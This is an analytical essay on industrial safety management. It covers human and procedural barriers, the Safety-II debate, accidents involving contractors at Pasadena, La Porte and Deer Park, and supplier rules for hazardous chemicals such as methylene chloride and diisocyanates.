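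Some problems develop too slowly to show up on a daily panel. Hauge and Øien describe a separate method for reviewing operational conditions that covers seven topics, including work practice, competence and workload. A company could use it to check whether operators on a full roster have worked so much overtime that they are likely to respond more slowly.

### Why companies struggle to write the requirements

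PSA updated its memorandum in 2017 partly because its audits had found that companies concentrated on technical elements and did little to identify the human contribution. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025), three HSE inspectors, describe a similar pattern in the British sector in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*. They found that companies generally had well-developed standards and checks for equipment. Companies also managed staffing and competence, but commonly without formal performance standards. Standards for tasks were the weakest. Most companies' management systems did not explain how to design a performance standard for a task, what criteria to include or how to check performance against it.

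The inspectors also analysed Havtil's inspection reports and found that companies in Norway had often failed to develop these standards or had made too little progress on them. This finding is more serious than the British one because Norwegian rules explicitly require the standards. Bunn and colleagues suggest that the problem may lie in the methods companies use. They give no counts, so it isn't clear how many companies fall short. Havtil's *How to reduce the risk of errors when handling maritime incidents*, which deals with systems such as ballast and positioning, says that its more recent audits have again found weaknesses in barrier management.

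Part of the difficulty is that many of the usual properties suit equipment better than people. Hauge and Øien took 16 types of requirement that PSA had mentioned and tried to apply each to people and procedures. For a firewall, the ability to withstand loads means surviving an explosion of a stated pressure. For a person, they interpreted it as having a substitute if that person is incapacitated, and for a procedure, they suggested laminating it.

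A 2016 white paper from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) offers a better starting point. As Bunn and colleagues summarise it, a standard for human performance should:

1. apply to a specific threat and state the goal;
2. name who detects the problem, decides, acts and provides support;
3. state the competence each person needs;
4. set times for starting and finishing;
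5. define success, including the tolerance allowed;
6. document how the crew will carry out the operations most critical to the barrier.

By these criteria, "presses the button within two minutes of the alarm" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether one detector is enough to act on or whether the operator needs a supervisor's permission. A fuller version might require the control-room operator to close the valves, without asking permission, within two minutes after two detectors in the same area show gas, and to confirm on the display that both valves have shut.

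Companies may already have the information they need. Many British offshore companies carry out safety critical task analysis, which breaks a task into steps and examines how people might get each one wrong. But Bunn and colleagues found that this work tended to be separate from barrier management, and that outside consultants often ran it. The people writing the barrier standard may therefore lack information that the consultants have, such as how long a shutdown takes.

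### Whether a procedure is part of the barrier

PSA does not accept a procedure as a barrier element. A procedure can describe what people need to do, but an element must have a specific role in performing the barrier function. PSA treats training mainly as a requirement for the people involved or as something that affects how well they perform.

PSA defines operational elements as tasks. Hauge and Øien instead treat the task as part of the function and count the written instructions as the operational element, but only if somebody needs them "there and then". A checklist for starting up a subsea well can qualify because the operator can't reasonably be expected to memorise it, but instructions for pressing a shutdown button do not. The oil company Statoil also defined operational elements as tasks, but had no explicit category for organisational elements.

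There are other classifications. According to Bunn and colleagues, CIEHF calls procedures organisational elements. *Standardization of barrier definitions* (2016), from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), lists management systems separately from hardware and human barriers.

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, treats procedures and training as supports that keep a barrier working. A bow-tie diagram shows the loss of control, such as a gas leak, in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and barriers along the lines between them. Anything that could stop a barrier from working is a degradation factor. For a gas leak, the operator's shutdown is part of the barrier. Confusion about which button closes which valves is a degradation factor, and training is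 a support that helps prevent it.

None of these positions implies that a document can isolate a leak by itself, so they differ less than they seem to. The choice between them mainly affects what a company checks. If the procedure is an element, an auditor can mark it as satisfactory because the latest copy is in the control room, without finding out whether anyone can close the valves in time. Treating it as a support makes that mistake less likely. Hauge and Øien's approach has a practical advantage for long, rarely performed tasks, because a missing checklist counts as a failed element and somebody has to deal with it.

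### What the company intends and what it assumes

In *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, McLeod (2016) argues that we can be confident in a control that depends on people only if it is specific to one hazardous event, independent of other controls, effective and open to checking, much like a protection layer in LOPA. To judge whether it will be effective, McLeod separates intentions, which the team designing the controls can influence (such as a clearly labelled valve), from expectations, which the team has to assume (such as operators stopping work if they are in doubt).

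In one of McLeod's examples, a crew preparing to inspect a pipeline was pumping nitrogen into a launcher, the chamber used to insert an inspection tool. They did not know that the valve between the launcher and the pipeline was closed. The launcher could safely hold 350 psi, but it had no relief valve, and the nitrogen truck's pressure trip was set at 6,000 psi. The needle on the launcher's 100 psi gauge swung almost instantly all the way round to zero. The crew thought this meant no nitrogen was flowing and asked for more pressure. The launcher failed within two minutes.

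The crew had held a safety review before starting, but it did not prevent the accident. They were also expected to stop if in doubt, but they had no doubt. Even if a company had written "stop if in doubt" into its requirements, this crew would have complied until the accident. A relief valve, or a truck trip set below 350 psi, would not have depended on anyone realising that the gauge was misleading.

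McLeod's other example shows how an expectation can lapse unnoticed. Operators took samples through hard-to-operate valves up to 15 feet above the ground. When a new procedure required more frequent sampling, they began leaving the valves open. This exposed the pipe to corrosive material for longer than its designers had assumed, and it eventually leaked and caught fire. A requirement to take samples on time would not have revealed the problem. The company needed to check that the valves were closed between samples, but McLeod doubts that a risk-assessment team would have foreseen this sequence. Writing down expectations should therefore expose some weak controls, though McLeod's two cases don't show how many.

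### A requirement without a probability

A company can use a performance requirement to check whether people did what was required, but the requirement does not necessarily provide the probability of failure on demand (PFD) used in LOPA. In Hauge and Øien's examples, a valve that releases pressure must have a PFD below 0.005, while the operator's action has only a time limit.

Suppose operators on one platform meet the two-minute limit in all ten of their drills. They have met the requirement, but ten successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so they don't justify even the usual PFD of 0.1. Operators on another platform miss the limit in 6 of 300 drills. They have breached the requirement six times, but their failure rate of about 2% comfortably supports a PFD of 0.1 if the drills resemble real alarms.

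LOPA is also stricter about counting the same people twice. Hauge and Øien find that a few roles, especially control-room operators, are responsible for many critical tasks. The operator who isolates the leak may also have to relieve the pressure and sound the general alarm. That operator could meet the requirement for each task in separate drills and still be unable to do all three at once. Norway's independence rule should prevent companies from relying on one person in this way, but "sufficient independence" is open to interpretation. Standards Norway's *Annex K* (2026), a presentation on barriers for marine systems, is more explicit and lists both a single operator failure and a single technical failure among the failures the design must address.

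The Norwegian approach is more useful for maintaining a human response, while LOPA is more useful for deciding whether the platform also needs an automatic shutdown. Under Section 5, a company has to drill the response and record who is absent wherever the response is part of a necessary barrier, even if it earns no credit in LOPA. A company could serve both purposes by adding a success rate to the time limit, such as responding within two minutes in at least nine out of ten unannounced drills, and keeping the results long enough to test whether it meets that rate.

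## The Safety-II case against ranking procedures below hardware

A performance requirement lets a company check whether operators did what it expected. Some safety researchers object to ranking people below hardware because they think such checks miss operators' main contribution, which is coping with situations that no requirement covers. Their objection is mostly not a defence of written procedures, though it can sound like one.

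### Two definitions of safety

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for hospitals, defines the main terms. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. If something fails, or an assessment finds an unacceptable risk, the organisation looks for the cause and removes it or adds a barrier. People count mainly as a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system. Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. People count as a resource because they adjust their work when conditions change.

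Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, which dates from the 2000s. Its central idea is that good and bad outcomes both come from the adjustments people make in everyday work. For example, doing paperwork while a tank fills may save an operator time on most nights but cause them to miss a rising level one night. Hollnagel and colleagues call the job that managers and designers have in mind "work-as-imagined" and the job people actually do "work-as-done".

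Dekker (2003) had already applied similar reasoning to procedures in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*. He prefers to treat a procedure as a resource, so that safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. In the usual model, a procedure describes the safest way to do a job, and safety comes from following it.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) looks ahead to accidents that haven't happened, but otherwise it fits the description of Safety-I well. It splits an accident into separate events and treats each protection as either working or failing. The argument against it, and against the ranking behind it, runs roughly as follows:

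1. Work as done always differs from work as written.
2. People's adjustments usually prevent accidents.
3. An assessment that counts people only as sources of error hides this.
4. Adding barriers and rules can make a system harder to run safely.

If all four are true, a ranking that puts human action near the bottom undervalues it.

### Twelve changed steps in every fill

The best numbers on the first premise come from work much like the depot's. In *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026) studied operators at an American petrochemical company who transferred chemicals between storage tanks and railcars or trucks. Fourteen operators wore hard-hat cameras, and three researchers compared the video with 1,422 steps in 40 written procedures.

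The operators departed from the procedure in 32.9% of the steps, an average of nearly 12 steps per procedure. They changed the order in about 15% of the steps, used a different method in about 10%, and skipped or added something in about 8%. The 32.9% figure is imprecise because the three researchers initially disagreed about a quarter of the steps and settled those by discussion. The operators also knew they were on camera, which may have made them follow the procedures more closely than usual.

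The first premise is therefore true of whole jobs, though these operators did about two-thirds of the individual steps as written. This also supports Dekker's point about accident investigations. If an ordinary fill contains a dozen departures from the procedure, investigators of any accident will probably find some, whether or not those departures contributed to it.

### What the adjustments achieve

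Ashraf and colleagues take the success of all 40 filmed tasks as a sign that the operators' adaptations were positive. But that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, and a chemical plant needs a far lower one. The study also has no comparison group, so the operators might have done just as well, or better, by following every step.

Ashraf and colleagues sorted the adaptations into three kinds: normal local practice, time-savers and extra safety checks. Supervisors, experienced operators and procedure writers first interpreted the adaptations, and interviews with four operators in 2024 refined those interpretations. These categories give a site better words than "violation" for discussing departures from procedure. However, the researchers define time-savers as changes that maintain safety, and nobody independently measured whether the changes did.

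A study of a Dutch air force squadron separated the effects more carefully. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 of the squadron's 55 members and collected 33 situations in which its goals conflicted. In 22 of these, members had worked out an informal solution. The researchers judged that 19 of the solutions improved productivity, but only four improved safety and four made it slightly worse.

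| Informal solutions | Number | Improved safety | Slightly increased risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the rules | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Breaking a rule or guideline | 12 | 1 | 3 |

These counts are too small to show that breaking a rule makes an adaptation riskier, and they depend on what members chose to describe. But they don't support the claim that adaptations usually prevent accidents. Most of the adaptations helped the squadron get its work done. Members had tested only one of the 22 for new risks, and had hidden seven of the 12 rule-breaking ones from the rest of the organisation.

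Dekker's evidence for the second premise includes naval aircraft carriers, whose crews had a remarkable safety record although they wrote down little of how they worked. This shows that people can run a dangerous operation well without detailed procedures, but not whether written procedures would have made the carriers safer.

### Catches that leave no record

The third premise misdescribes LOPA, where an operator's response to an alarm can earn a credit of ten. It is right about many of the other things operators do to prevent accidents.

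Suppose the depot's operators choose the wrong tank ten times a year and notice nine of those mistakes before any petrol flows. The site's records show one misdirected transfer a year, and the assessor uses that as the frequency of the initiating event. The nine catches reduce the risk tenfold, as much as a protection layer would, but they don't appear as a separate item in the assessment. The recorded frequency already includes their effect, so adding a credit for them would count them twice.

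But if the depot cuts a post and operators then notice only five of the ten mistakes, misdirected transfers rise from one a year to five, and the old figure stays in the assessment until somebody counts again. When Formosa removed the group leaders who used to help operators at Illiopolis, a calculation that left them out would not have changed. A depot can guard against this without giving people a new credit by recording how many mistakes operators catch, as well as how many they make.

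### When more protection makes the work harder

Dekker describes a double bind for people who face a surprise. If they stick to a procedure that no longer fits, they may cause an accident and be blamed for being inflexible, but if they depart from it without knowing enough, they may cause one and be blamed for breaking the rules. Pressure to comply makes people wait for more evidence before they adapt, and in an emergency they may not have time to wait.

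Dekker illustrates this with a passenger jet that crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot favoured a rapid descent, while the captain wanted to work through the checklists. The example shows the dilemma but not the harm from choosing wrongly, because Canadian investigators concluded that even an immediate descent would not have got the aircraft down in time. Better evidence comes from the Halden simulator, where some crews were too absorbed in a procedure to question false level readings.

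Rules can also do harm by taking up time. Drew Rae and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities performed in the name of safety that do nothing to make operational work safer. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an account of the research by the software company myosh, reports that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, so adding one was easier than removing one. Hollnagel and colleagues note that some public health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force, too many for anyone to keep consulting while treating patients.

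None of this shows how many accidents clutter causes. It is still plausible that clutter causes some, since an operator filling in a redundant form isn't watching the tank. Hardware can also take up operators' attention, as the flood of alarms at Milford Haven showed. But clutter, as Rae and colleagues define it, consists of paperwork and activities, so this part of the critique gives a depot more reason to cut its procedures than to remove a trip.

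### Credit for people or for documents

The critique could support two conclusions. One is that people deserve more credit than assessors give them. The other is that written procedures do.

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two views of them. In the first, experts at the top write rules that limit what operators may do, and managers try to suppress violations. In the second, rules are patterns that skilled operators develop locally, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to the situation.

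The second view weakens the case for crediting documents, even though it supports crediting people. A manager who cited Safety-II to claim a factor of 0.1 for the filling procedure would be relying on a theory that attributes safe transfers to operators' skill in departing from that procedure. Dekker says outright that procedures can't guarantee safety. LOPA's originators take much the same position on documents, although they start from opposite assumptions.

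Procedures still have value under this critique. One of the squadron's informal solutions was to combine the rules into a single file with shortcuts, because finding them on an iPad during training took time and attention. The researchers judged that this improved both safety and productivity.

Hale and Borys want to combine the two views by making monitoring and adapting rules central to how they are managed. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied safety rules at a Norwegian oil and gas organisation, quote Hale and Borys's advice to "stop bitching about the gap" and start closing it. At the depot, the operators who fill the tanks would help rewrite the procedure, and a supervisor would regularly ask them which steps they change and why. A procedure that fits the job better should reduce mistakes, and that benefit is already included in LOPA's initiating event frequency.

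Giving people more credit for adaptability is harder to express in a calculation, because LOPA needs a defined action that a supervisor can test, and adaptability is valuable for the actions that nobody has defined. A supervisor can stage the same high alarm 30 times, but an unexpected fault would surprise operators only the first time. Staging 30 different faults would avoid that problem, but the supervisor would have thought of them all beforehand, so a good score might not carry over to a fault that nobody had imagined. The sensible response is to fund enough experienced staff, spare time and practice without claiming numerical credit for them.

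### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that people need to adapt but rejects Safety-II. In *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), she argues that no industry practises Safety-I as its critics describe it. Engineers have long tried to prevent accidents before they happen, and they keep people in automated systems because people can handle unexpected events.

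She also finds the definitions too vague to use. A chemical plant may meet its daily production quota, which counts as something going right, and release toxic chemicals on the same day. Counting successes is therefore a poor measure of safety unless somebody first specifies which losses matter. This criticism is fair and applies to the filming study, where a completed fill counted as a success.

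Leveson's most important objection is that people who skip a step and see nothing go wrong learn that skipping it is safe. Suppose that omitting the dip raises the chance of an overflow from one in a million transfers to one in 100,000. An operator who does 100 transfers a year for 30 years and never dips has a 97% chance of retiring without seeing an overflow, so even that much experience would probably not reveal that the risk was ten times higher.

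Dekker lists the same mechanism among the reasons why departures become normal, so the two sides agree on it. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) found something similar among road-maintenance workers, who underestimated some risks even though the outcomes were known. At Texas City, the liquid level had risen above the gauge's range during 14 earlier start-ups without an explosion.

Leveson goes too far, however, in suggesting that investigators already know why things usually go right. A manager who believed the written procedures at the petrochemical plant would have been wrong about a third of the steps. Leveson herself wants companies to check during operation that designers' assumptions still hold, and filming ordinary fills is one way to do so. The film can show what operators do, but someone still has to analyse the hazard to work out whether those actions are safe.

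Her reply doesn't support LOPA either, but it shows that one can reject much of the arithmetic and still prefer hardware to a rule. She thinks linear chains of failures explain too little in complex systems, and she calls the accuracy of calculated accident probabilities controversial. Yet she puts eliminating a hazard first. Hospitals can use tubes that physically can't fit the wrong connector, while policies can reduce misconnections but probably won't eliminate them.

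### An unexpected leak and a thousand ordinary transfers

The book chapter *Approaches to Safety: One Size Does Not Fit All* distinguishes "ultra-adaptive", "high reliability" and "ultra-safe" ways of managing risk. The depot needs more than one of them, depending on what happens during a transfer.

Suppose a gasket fails on a section of pipe that the hazard study overlooked, upstream of the tank's shut-off valve. Petrol sprays onto the ground while the level in the tank stays below both alarms, so the high-high trip doesn't activate, however reliable it is. The filling procedure doesn't cover such a leak. An operator notices that the tank is filling too slowly, goes to look, and phones the pipeline controller to stop the pumps. If operators would catch half of such leaks in time, they would halve the risk from them. LOPA includes neither the leak nor any credit for the operators, because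 it covers only the scenarios that a team has identified.

The operator can do this only if the depot provides the means. Leveson, drawing on the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, sets three conditions: people must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and have some way to intervene. At the depot, that requires a reliable level reading, somebody free to visit the yard, and a controller who answers at night and will stop the flow on request. Much of people's ability to adapt in an emergency depends on hardware chosen beforehand. At Fukushima in 2011, trained operators lost their instruments and much of their ability to act when the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement.

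By contrast, the depot repeats the ordinary transfer 1,000 times and must stop filling at the same level each time. If operators stop too late five times, a trip with a failure probability of 0.01 reduces the expected number of overflows from five to 0.05. Flexibility adds little at that point, and Hollnagel and colleagues themselves expect little need for adjustments in well-engineered systems such as manufacturing.

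If the depot's operators adapted as many steps as those at the petrochemical plant, 1,000 transfers would include about 12,000 changed steps. Most would probably be harmless, such as checking two labels in the opposite order. But if one change in 1,000 removed a check that mattered, about 12 transfers would go ahead without it, and very likely none would cause an overflow that revealed the mistake. A captive key can enforce the few steps whose order matters and leave operators free to arrange the rest.

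## Rules that contractors and customers are trusted to follow

A depot can film its own operators, ask them which steps they change, and fit a lock where the order of steps matters. It has much less control over a contractor's crew that comes in for one night, and almost none over a customer who takes the petrol away. For these people it relies mainly on contractual controls, which are rules that one organisation writes and another carries out. Examples are a condition on a contractor's permit, a term of sale, a warning on a label, and the terms of use of an AI system.

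Contractual controls have all the ordinary weaknesses of procedures, and the organisation that writes the rule also sees less of the work. A depot supervisor can watch a transfer on any night, but a solvent maker never sees most of the workshops that use its product. The organisation that writes the rule and the one that follows it also have different incentives. A contractor on a fixed price gains by finishing early, while the plant's owner pays for most of the damage from an explosion.

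Instructions to contractors and customers also pass through more people. If three people in turn each pass on an instruction correctly 95% of the time, it reaches the fourth person correctly only about 86% of the time. At Buncefield, the maker of the high-level switch knew that the padlock kept the switch in working order, but that knowledge did not reach the depot's staff through the installer.

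Contracting work out can also make it safer. A specialist crew that does a job every week should make fewer mistakes than a technician who does it once in five years. But the plant gets that benefit only if the contractor actually sends specialists.

### What American law asks of the plant and the contractor

On 23 October 1989, an explosion at the Phillips 66 plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. A crew from Fish Engineering and Construction was clearing a blocked pipe on a reactor when a valve opened and released flammable gas. Phillips's corporate rules required a second barrier whenever anyone opened such a pipe, but the plant's procedure for this job left it out. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Proposes Big Fine After Houston Blast*, Fish had done nearly all the site's maintenance for about 17 years, and four of the dead worked for it.

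OSHA blamed both companies. According to J. J. Keller, it proposed penalties of about $5.7 million for Phillips and $730,000 for Fish. OSHA's head, Gerard Scannell, said Fish had "become accustomed to tolerating" Phillips's violations as well as taking part in them.

Unions told Congress that Pasadena was part of a wider problem with poorly trained contract workers, according to SAFTENG's *The infamous "Process Safety Contractor Safety Study" by the John Gray Institute*. OSHA commissioned the John Gray Institute study, and the industry disputed its criticism of training, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (1991) reports. OSHA then invited new comments on the contractor section of its proposed process safety rule. The final rule took effect in May 1992.

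Paragraph (h) of that rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, divides duties between the plant (the host employer) and the contract employer. This table summarises the main duties from eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, as in force in August 2026.

| Subject | Host employer | Contract employer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a contractor | Obtains and evaluates information on its safety performance | |
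| Hazards | Tells the contract employer about known fire, explosion and toxic hazards | Instructs each worker in them |
| Skills | | Trains each worker and records how it checked that the worker understood |
| Site rules | Writes safe work practices and controls entry | Makes sure each worker follows them |
| Follow-up | Periodically evaluates the contractor and keeps an injury log | Tells the host about hazards it finds or creates |

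Under paragraph (h), therefore, the host has to tell the contractor about hazards and the contractor has to tell the crew, but the host has no duty to warn the crew directly. The host also has to evaluate the contractor "periodically", which could mean reading a file once a year, so it can meet these duties without watching any of the work.

The paragraph covers maintenance, repair and similar work on or near a hazardous process, but not deliveries. The rule as a whole also exempts flammable liquids stored in ordinary unpressurised tanks, so it would probably not cover the petrol depot if the depot were in the United States.

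### A qualified crew at La Porte

In July 2021, LyondellBasell needed to repair a leaking pipe at its acetic acid plant in La Porte, Texas. A valve separated the pipe from a reactor that held about 164,000 pounds of hot acid mixture under pressure. The company's isolation procedure, which was meant to protect the repair crew, allowed this type of valve only if somebody could lock it by hand. Staff therefore decided to remove its actuator, the device that turns the valve, and fit a chain and padlock, which was a more dangerous job than the repair.

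The contractor, Turn2, told LyondellBasell that it had a qualified night crew available. LyondellBasell relied on that assurance and thought the job was simple, according to *Fatal Release of Acetic Acid and Methyl Iodide Mixture* (2023), the Chemical Safety Board's report on the accident. An operator showed Turn2's foreman which actuator to remove, and LyondellBasell issued a permit. Neither company gave the crew a procedure or any training for that valve. The three men had been working as welders or welders' helpers, although a Turn2 manager said two of them had removed actuators before.

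The crew undid the bolts that held the actuator on, but they also undid the nuts that held the valve's cover in place. When they prised at a tight coupling, the pressure blew the valve apart and the reactor emptied. Two of the men died and the third was seriously injured.

LyondellBasell had checked that the crew knew where to work, but not that they knew how to do the job. An operator who understood the valve could have asked the foreman to point to the bolts he planned to undo, which would have taken about a minute.

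The use of contractors doesn't fully explain the accident. CSB found four earlier cases, going back to 1977, in which somebody removed the wrong bolts from a plug valve, and at an ExxonMobil refinery in 2016 the person doing the work was an operator. The valve at La Porte had a newer design that let people remove the actuator without disturbing the parts that held the pressure, but nothing on it showed which parts those were. LyondellBasell has since fitted tamper-resistant devices over the cover fasteners. These help regardless of who does the work, unlike a contract clause about qualified crews.

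### An operator for every opening at Deer Park

The PEMEX refinery at Deer Park, Texas, had a more specific rule for a job on 10 October 2024. The permit said "Ops present for each break", meaning that a refinery operator had to be there when a crew from the contractor Repcon opened the pipes. The crew had to remove 15 blinds, metal plates that seal off sections of pipe. The last two were in pipes for acid gas, which is about 90% hydrogen sulfide and can kill almost at once.

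According to CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), an operator showed the crew that the pipes at the first 13 locations were empty and watched them remove 12 of the blinds there. He then left for other work and went home at the end of his shift. He recalled telling Repcon's foreman to alert an operator before opening the acid gas pipes. The foreman thought that the rule applied only to the first opening that morning and that he had permission to continue.

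Two of the crew then came to two identical pipes, five feet apart. The tag for the correct one hung on a railing above it, where they did not see it. They chose the other pipe because they took the red locking device on it as a marker. That pipe belonged to a unit that was still running. About 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide escaped, killing one of the two men and a worker from a different contractor about 250 feet downwind.

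PEMEX had also relied on the foreman to warn the crew that part of the plant was running. He knew this, but the crew thought the job was part of the maintenance shutdown of a neighbouring unit, where they had been working for at least ten days and which had been emptied and isolated. Several operators told investigators that moving crews between running and shut-down units was a bad idea. A box on the permit had also been checked to show that somebody had considered the danger to people working nearby, although nobody had filled in the form for that assessment. One operator said the box "probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it".

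Average compliance with a rule is a poor guide to risk when most of the danger lies in a few of the tasks. The operator attended 12 of the first 13 pipe removals, or 92%, so an audit of the permit rule at lunchtime might have looked reassuring. But those pipes were empty, and nobody from the refinery attended the dangerous removal.

PEMEX has since required the workers, as well as the foreman, to attend the walk-through before this kind of job, and its operators now speak to the workers directly. These are still administrative controls, but they no longer rely on the foreman to pass information to the workers.

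Accidents of this kind can happen even when people follow their instructions. At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, in May 2025, contractors opened the piece of equipment named in their paperwork, but Olin's staff had emptied and tagged an identical one instead. About 8,000 pounds of chlorine escaped.

The CSB wants a standard way of marking equipment that a crew is about to open, and cites hospitals' efforts to stop surgeons operating on the wrong part of the body. Hospitals that adopted better checks had 46% to 63% fewer cases with an identifiable risk of such a mistake, depending on the stage of care. This is encouraging, but it does not quite support the CSB's conclusion that marking standards have reduced the mistakes, because the figures count risky cases rather than wrong operations.

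### Rules that travel with a product

A manufacturer has even less contact with the people who use its chemicals. Product stewardship is the idea that the manufacturer should still take some responsibility for how others transport, use and dispose of those chemicals. The chemical industry made this part of Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that began in Canada in 1985 and spread to the United States and many other countries.

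Trade associations wrote the Responsible Care codes and member companies carried them out, so the programme offers evidence on how well rules work when one organisation writes them for others. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that American members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members, at a time when the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties. But Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by about two-thirds. The difference may arise because a plant suffers from its own accidents, while much of the harm from its emissions falls on its neighbours. Neither study measured whether customers used the products safely.

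Suppliers usually tell business customers about hazards through a safety data sheet, a document with 16 standard sections on matters such as first aid, storage and protective equipment. Under the European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, suppliers of many hazardous substances must also attach "exposure scenarios", which set out conditions of safe use such as ventilation, gloves or a maximum number of hours. A business that uses the substance (a "downstream user") must generally apply these conditions or show by its own assessment that its way of working is safe. It must also tell the supplier if the recommended measures seem inappropriate.

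The safety data sheet, the first link in this chain, is often faulty. In an enforcement project that the European Chemicals Agency reported in 2024, inspectors checked more than 2,500 sheets and found 35% non-compliant. An earlier project, reported in 2013, found faults in 52%. Some faults concern format and would not mislead anyone. But even a faultless sheet is no evidence that the customer has read it or that the ventilation was on.

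### Methylene chloride in a bathroom

Methylene chloride strips paint quickly, but its vapour is heavier than air and can make a person unconscious within minutes. American paint removers containing it carried warnings for decades. In 2012, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described 13 deaths between 2000 and 2011 among people refinishing bathtubs. They worked in poorly ventilated bathrooms, with inadequate respirators or none. Six of the ten products involved were marketed for aircraft, and none of the labels mentioned bathtubs.

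The warnings were also hard to comply with. The usual cartridge respirator does not protect reliably against methylene chloride, so a worker who can't ventilate the room well enough needs a supply of clean air from outside, which few people stripping a bathtub would have had.

Hoang and colleagues (2021) counted 85 deaths from methylene chloride in the United States between 1980 and 2018, 74 of them at work. Like accident reports, this count is evidence that warnings and workplace rules can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

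Large retailers, including Lowe's and Home Depot, announced in 2018 that they would stop selling these paint removers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned their sale for consumer use in 2019. The ban also stopped retailers from selling them to tradespeople, who could still buy them from specialist distributors. The death count ends in 2018, so it can't show whether the ban worked. But inspectors can check compliance with a ban far more easily than compliance with a label, because they can visit shops instead of the many bathrooms where people use the removers.

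According to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, EPA prohibited 40 uses of methylene chloride in 2024 and set workplace requirements for the other 13, including an exposure limit about ten times stricter than OSHA's. On 15 September 2026, a federal appeals court struck the rule down, finding that EPA had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence. When a court strikes down a rule, the earlier one normally applies again, so the 2019 consumer ban should survive.

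### Warning, training, auditing and refusing to sell

A supplier can do more than print a warning.

| What the supplier does | What it learns about use | What a careless customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Trains | Who attended and passed | Nothing, unless sales depend on passing |
| Audits | What customers do on the day of the visit | Perhaps the contract |
| Refuses to sell | Depends on how it chooses its customers | The product, until another supplier sells it |

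An audit works best when the supplier is willing to act on it. Suppose a company sells a solvent to 200 workshops, and 40 of them use it without proper ventilation. The company audits all 200, identifies 30 of the 40 and stops supplying those 30. If nobody else sells the solvent, the number of unsafe users falls from 40 to 10. If half of the 30 find another supplier, the number falls only to 25, and the company has lost 30 customers. A legal limit on sales can prevent this, because it applies to competitors too.

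The European Union chose training to control the risk from diisocyanates, which can cause asthma and are used in polyurethane foams, paints and glues. According to the law, they caused an estimated 5,000-plus new cases of occupational asthma a year. Since 24 August 2023, industrial and professional users of products with at least 0.1% diisocyanates by weight have had to complete training before using them and renew it every five years. Employers must document the training, and suppliers must tell customers about the requirement and print it on the packaging.

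This rule is stronger than a warning because an inspector can ask for the certificate. But the supplier can sell without seeing one, and the injury studies reviewed by Dyreborg and colleagues give little reason to expect a large effect from training alone.

The law also requires EU countries to report cases of occupational asthma, which provides a way to measure the law's success. Those reports will take time to show whether it is working, because asthma can develop after years of exposure and doctors may not link it to work. Urine samples taken at the end of a shift would show sooner whether trained workers are absorbing less.

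### Whether to assume that workers wear respirators

EPA has to decide how far to trust such rules across whole industries. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, it judges whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk in the ways people use it. That judgement can depend on whether EPA assumes workers wear protective equipment, and EPA has changed its position on this several times.

When EPA evaluated its first ten chemicals after Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, it made assumptions about which workplace controls existed and whether people followed them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. In 2021, EPA stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment, and it made this approach part of a 2024 rule, according to AIHA's *Final Rule Outlines Changes to EPA's Risk Evaluation Process* (2024). EPA reasoned that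 the assumption could lead it to underestimate the risk. Industry groups and unions challenged the rule in court, and the unions argued that the law forbids EPA to consider protective equipment at all.

In September 2025, EPA proposed to consider reasonably available information on the controls and equipment that workplaces use. AIHA (2025), an association of occupational hygienists, quotes the proposal as covering the "implementation and use" of these measures. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Chemical Risk Evaluations* (2025) says it would consider the equipment that workers "should use". The difference matters because a legal requirement to wear a respirator is not evidence that anyone wears it. UCSF PRHE (2025), an academic group at the University of California, San Francisco, asked EPA to exclude all protective equipment, partly because workers often can't get suitable equipment.

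The court that struck down the methylene chloride rule also rejected EPA's assumption that workers go without protective equipment when the record indicates that they wear it. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that EPA sent its final revised rule on risk evaluation procedures to the White House budget office on 4 November 2026. The revised rule was still under review on 23 November, so it had not yet replaced the 2024 rule, which conflicts with the court's reading of the law.

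Both extreme assumptions can be badly wrong. OSHA expects a half-mask respirator in a proper programme to reduce the amount of contaminant a worker breathes in to a tenth, and some full-face respirators to reduce it to a fiftieth. The table shows average exposure relative to wearing no respirator, assuming a steady concentration in the air.

| Share of the time worn | Half-mask | Full-face |
|---|---|---|
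| 100% | 10% | 2% |
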